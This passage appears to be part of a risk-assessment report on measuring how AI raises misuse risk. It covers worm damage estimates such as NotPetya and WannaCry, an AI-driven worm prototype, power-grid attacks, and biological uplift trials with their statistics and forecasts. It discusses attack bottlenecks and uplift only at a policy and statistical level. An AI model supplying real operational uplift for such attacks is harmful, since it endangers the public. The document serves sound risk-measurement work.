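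NotPetya is the closest thing to such an event so far. It was a *worm*, malware that spreads between computers by itself, and Russia released it against Ukraine in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at roughly $10 billion. Its main source is an academic study that added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine to $7.3 billion in revenue lost further along their supply chains. The $1.8 billion is close to Clayton's 2019 estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for NotPetya and another worm, WannaCry, together, so most of the disagreement is about the indirect losses.

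The $10 billion estimate could be too high, because some of the lost revenue went to competitors or came in later. It could also be too low, because the study left out Ukrainian companies, and about 75% of the infections were in Ukraine. Allowing for the missing victims gives about $17 billion. A separate calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national loss, gives $2.6 billion. Estimates for older worms vary even more. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

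Suppose an attack the size of NotPetya, causing $10 billion in damage, happens at random once every ten years on average. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but any given five years have a 61% chance of containing no such attack, and an analyst who averaged those years would get zero. If AI tripled the frequency, the chance of five years without an attack would still be 22%. Even when an attack came, it would hardly show in the yearly total, since $10 billion is 2% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline.

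Luck also affects how bad each attack is. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which a researcher found seven hours after the attack began. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry did $1 billion to $4 billion of damage, and that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done around $100 billion. The historical average would be much higher if nobody had found the switch so quickly.

### A narrow bottleneck for worms and a broad one for the grid

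With so few cases, Halstead and Righetti concentrated on what stops people from launching such worms. They think the main obstacle is writing exceptionally powerful attack code that takes over widely used software without the user doing anything. A leak in 2017 supports their view. Someone released code of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within about two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used it.

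The same accident also counts against a simple version of the theory, because removing the main bottleneck did not produce a flood of attacks. The leak gave every hacker the code, but the two large worms that followed both came from states. Less skilled hackers may have lacked other abilities, or may have run out of time as companies installed the fix.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write such code within three months. By default, the scenario assumed that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold,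 to tens of billions of dollars.

Experts and forecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but they disagreed about the probabilities that went into it, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For a team of ten experienced hackers without further help from AI, the median expert gave a 1% chance of being able to write the code and a 5% chance of managing the rest of the worm. The forecasters gave 25% and 50%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.05% and 12.5%, a 250-fold difference. Only four experts answered that round, so one person could have moved the experts' median a long way.

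Trends in past cyberattacks can't reliably predict the damage from a catastrophic attack on the American power grid, which would be far larger than any on record. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026, estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people, or roughly $1,000 per person. That is about 10,000 times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

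The report finds that no single technical skill is the obstacle to a $100 billion attack on the grid. An attacker would have to coordinate many different abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets, and the states most capable of this have strong reasons not to try outside a war. A developer who tests a model's ability to write code therefore learns more about the risk of worms than about the risk of blackouts. GovAI concludes that the grid scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards and that $10 billion attacks, which look considerably easier, may be a more useful one.

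The lack of past disasters is only weak evidence that the risk is low. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, although a senior energy official considered it increasingly exposed. Twenty years without such a breach would be statistically compatible with any yearly probability from zero to about 14%.

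For risks like these, a developer would learn more from the estimated chance that damage exceeds $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion than from an average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests reporting such chances, and acknowledges that its method, which relies on experts' estimates of averages, handles extreme losses badly.

### When capability outruns the data

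All these estimates rely in some way on records of the past, and AI's hacking skills have changed faster than those records. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025. When Halstead and Righetti ran their survey, AI systems were good at finding flaws in software but poor at writing code to exploit them. The median expert expected AI to reach the level described in the survey in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits. By July 2026, Halstead and Righetti considered both forecasts conservative and could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would already meet their definition.

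New kinds of attack are a more basic problem because they have no past frequency. In June 2026 a University of Toronto team led by Nicolas Papernot described an AI-driven worm that could target any known flaw. A prototype spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Scientific American noted that the team had kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, and that it could learn, unlike earlier worms, which could only follow fixed instructions. Halstead and Righetti's estimates exclude worms that can rewrite themselves in this way, so their figures could be sound for the worms of 2017 but still omit the most important new risk.

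That is a good argument for wide ranges and frequent updates, but it does not justify any particular large number. The Toronto experiment shows that such a worm can work on a test network, but not how many people would release one or how well it would work against companies trying to stop it.

Defenders can use AI too, and their small improvements also multiply across the steps of an attack. In the ransomware example, AI raised the chance of success from 6.4% to 11%. If defenders then made each of the nine steps 5% less likely to succeed, the chance would fall back to 6.9%. The SaferAI-led team left such responses out because it assumed that attackers adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or two, but leaving out defenders' responses makes the estimates less reliable the further ahead they extend.

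Past improvements in security give defenders some reason for hope. From 1998 to 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even tens of millions of computers. Better security largely ended this, and the major worms of recent years have come from states. Governments are now trying to use AI to improve security further. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the White House had launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to protect critical infrastructure with AI.

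The respondents in the worm survey also considered giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk compared with an immediate open release, though they disagreed about how much. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and the 2017 attacks are a reason for that doubt. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw one to two months before WannaCry and NotPetya struck, but hundreds of thousands of computers still didn't have it. An AI system that only found flaws faster would not have helped those victims, because the fix already existed and they hadn't installed it.

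## Biological misuse: measuring uplift where past harm is close to zero

Large computer worms are rare, but a few have struck, and people have estimated the damage. Biological attacks provide much less data. Righetti (2025) describes them as very rare in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. One of the best known, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States. AI companies' records add little so far. Gounder (2026) describes five cases in *Anthropic report* in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic found concerning, but five blocked conversations don't provide a yearly loss figure to scale up.

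The harm that worries people is far larger than anything on record. Righetti estimates that a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic would kill 100,000 to 10 million people. No such epidemic has ever happened. If the possible death tolls follow a log-normal distribution, the worst tenth of these epidemics account for more than half of the expected deaths.

### A 50% increase in an unknown number

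A claim that AI raises the risk by 50% means little without the starting probability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to estimate the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The table applies a 50% increase to each of these values, assuming 100,000 deaths per outbreak.

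| Starting probability per year | After a 50% increase | Added deaths per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.0075% | 2.5 |
| 0.3% | 0.45% | 150 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 500 |

History does little to narrow this range. Righetti estimates that, without AI, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year, or about one epidemic every 670 years. At that rate, 93% of 50-year periods would contain no such epidemic. A 50% increase in the rate would lower that share only to 89%, so nobody could detect the increase by waiting.

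Researchers have therefore concentrated on uplift, which they can measure without waiting for an attack. An *uplift trial* compares people who have an AI system with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. The trials have measured written plans, answers to test questions, and success in a laboratory.

### The first trials of written plans

The RAND Corporation and OpenAI both published trials in January 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as p = 0.64. If the model had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed 64%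 of the time. With 15 teams, the trial could have missed a considerable effect, and the p-value doesn't show how large that effect could be.

OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes this as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Both results are now out of date because the models are from 2023.

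By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 found that participants who used the model scored 2.53 times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result was one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that earlier trials of this kind had perhaps only eight to ten participants. In groups of that size, one person can change the ratio a lot. Suppose ten people with AI average 50% and ten without it average 20%, a ratio of 2.5. If one person in the second group had scored 80% instead of 20%, that group's average would rise to 26% and the ratio would fall to 1.9.

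### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone with a good plan still needs to be able to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps with the practical work. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the study.

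The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

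The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tested several outcomes and people who drop out may differ between the groups. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after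 seeing how few people succeeded.

### What a null result can rule out

The trial could easily have missed a real improvement. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 7.5%, which is a 50% uplift. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates,

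n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.025² ≈ 1,470

The trial had about 77 people in each group. By the same formula, it had roughly a 10% chance of detecting such a rise. Larger effects need far fewer people:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests suggested. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

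But the trial rules out large effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's threshold for concern is a model that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Mid-2025 models probably did not produce a gain that large on these tasks within eight weeks. The effect of several months of practice, or of a newer model, is less clear.

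Partial progress is useful to measure because a 50% uplift is much easier to detect when half the people would succeed without AI, as the last row of the table shows. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using their models, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% chance that AI helped people get further on each task. The results for the 21 steps aren't independent, though, because the same people attempted many of them. And if the last step is the bottleneck, getting more people halfway may not lead to more successes.

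The models may have caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at one step done entirely on a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had made all the right choices by their final attempt. Since 12 people went on to complete the task, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

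The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who got the computer work right may also have been better in the laboratory. But the finding weakens one popular explanation of the null result, that novices fail for lack of practical skill, however good the advice is. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

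### Four times as accurate on a test

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published a very different result in the same month as the laboratory trial. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat those experts on three of them.

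The effect is too large to be a fluke, but only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks. They came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they switched between working with AI and without it. The other 47 worked on programming tasks, typically one each. The comparison with experts may also be uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers describe the novices' time as ample.

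Scoring rules can also produce a large ratio from a moderate improvement. In three of the eight sets, questions listed several statements and people had to pick out all the true ones. Suppose each question has five statements and a novice judges each statement correctly 60% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the novice gets 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, of the questions right. If AI raises accuracy on each statement to 80%, the score rises to 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. The score is 4.2 times as high, although accuracy on each statement has risen by only a third.

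The ratio by which AI raises test success need not carry over to an attack, even if the test measures something an attacker needs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people can answer the test questions without AI and 800 can with it. Only 50 of the 1,000 have the laboratory skills for the work, and 40 of those 50 could already answer the questions, because the two abilities tend to go together. If AI enables the other 10 to answer them too, the number of people who can do both grows by a quarter, from 40 to 50, even though the number who can answer the questions has quadrupled.

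The two trials of early 2026 show this gap with largely the same generation of models. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in that trial could use o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

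A test can also understate how much AI can help. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so people with more practice using AI might have gained more.

### Larger trials with their own limits

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published a much larger planning trial. It covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 139 people took part in the biological section. Of these, 49 planned with an unreleased model and 45 with only the internet. The other 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

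The researchers found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, and in their summary they describe biology as the area with the least uplift. But their definition is strict, requiring a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised a plan with it.

That rule was impossible to satisfy on one measure. Experts rated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 0% to 100%, so a material improvement meant a rise of at least ten percentage points. In at least one set of ratings, biological plans made with the model's help averaged only 2.6%, so the rise would have been too small to count even if the control group had averaged zero. A ten-point rule makes sense for common outcomes, but it can hide a doubling or tripling of rare ones. The negative finding on biology is therefore more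 informative about measures such as accuracy and completeness, where scores had room to rise.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a small planning trial with a different comparison group, which used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial found no statistically significant difference between Kimi K3 and the company's model. Even a large trial with that result would not show how much either model helps people beyond internet access alone.

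No public laboratory trial of this size has tested people who already have relevant skills. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to start piloting such studies, and predicts that trials of many important threats will be substantially harder to run. A trial of novices can't show whether a model that does little for an undergraduate would save a trained biologist months or no time at all.

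### Forecasts are surveys

Estimating the probability of an epidemic from a trial requires numbers that no trial measures, such as how many people would want to attack. Researchers get these numbers through *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists when data are missing. This is a survey of opinions, and it can go wrong in the same ways as surveys of cybercrime losses.

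The largest such study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. When they were asked to assume that AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%.

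The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it differs from baseline harm as defined here because it is the experts' overall forecast, which includes whatever they expected AI to do by 2028. For any one expert, the two numbers are consistent only if the chance of AI passing the test in time was at most one in five, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants did expect AI to pass the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025.

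Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters later that year, the median for a similar question was still 0.3%. These were different panels, and the second may not have known about o3's result. Still, the comparison suggests that people raise their forecasts more when asked to imagine a capability than when it already exists.

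Parry and colleagues could also check some forecasts against an actual result, because they asked the forecasters to predict the laboratory trial's main result before the trial ended.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecaster, all groups | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three medians were too high, and the virologists' median was the furthest off, though there were only 17 virologists. People who know a subject well may forget how hard it is for beginners. The observed rate with AI is based on four successes, so the true rate could be more than twice as high, but it is unlikely to be near 40%.

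After learning the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then. In the Zurich guessing experiment, Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing others' answers made people agree more without making the group more accurate.

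### Which average to use

Forecasts of rare events vary widely, so the choice of average matters as much as it does for cybercrime losses. Suppose five forecasters give 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 2.3%, and the 10% forecast accounts for 88% of it. If the forecasts are honest guesses about the same quantity, the mean will probably be too high. But the median may be too low, as it was in the Zurich experiment.

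A serious argument for the mean, 2.3%, is that a government should act on that probability if it has no idea which of the five estimates is right and gives each an equal chance. Dropping the 10% estimate would be like deleting the largest loss from a victim survey. Researchers can instead ask the person who gave it for reasons, check their past forecasts, and publish the mean with and without it.

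The same choice arises within one person's estimate. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion, enough to reach the lower end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

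But those death figures are medians from a simulation, and a median barely reflects a long upper tail. If the results follow a log-normal curve, Righetti's range implies a mean of about 58,000 deaths a year with AI and 8,000 without it. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths, or $400 billion in harm. The range reflects one person's uncertainty, and the mean is the relevant figure if that range is right. But 11 reviewers of the report gave medians of 8,000 deaths with AI and 2,000 without it. That difference of 6,000 deaths would be worth only $50 billion, which is below the threshold.

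Some of the increase also comes from an assumption about motive. In the AI scenario, Righetti raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11% and doubles the proportion of capable graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. Righetti makes a similar change for people without a science degree. If willingness stayed the same, the probability with AI would be at least 40% lower. More people might well try something that had become easier, but none of the trials measured whether they would.

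### Restraint and the short record

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that a confident claim that AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Researchers have since run larger trials, but the only large laboratory trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. On this view, people who present a written plan or a high test score as evidence about epidemics repeat Detica's mistake of filling in the missing steps with assumptions.

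The opposing argument starts from the same lack of data. As with large worms, a short record will usually contain none of the rare events that account for most of the expected harm. Even at Righetti's estimate of a 1.0% annual chance of an epidemic with AI, 61% of 50-year periods would have none. A company that waited for recorded harm before adding safeguards might not add them until after the first epidemic.

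These positions conflict less than they seem to. The first limits what researchers can claim to have shown, including the claim that AI adds nothing, which a trial with nine successes can't establish. The second limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of attacks, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the risk, since we would see the same absence if the true risk were one in a million.

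A company can decide on safeguards without settling the probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are also opinions, but they suggest that experts who worry about AI think fairly ordinary measures would remove most of the added risk.

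Better trials would help more than further surveys of the same kind. GovAI's article calls for a new trial every six months and for companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside the study. Larger trials would also help. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 5% succeed without AI, detecting even the 2030 rate would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in the first trial.
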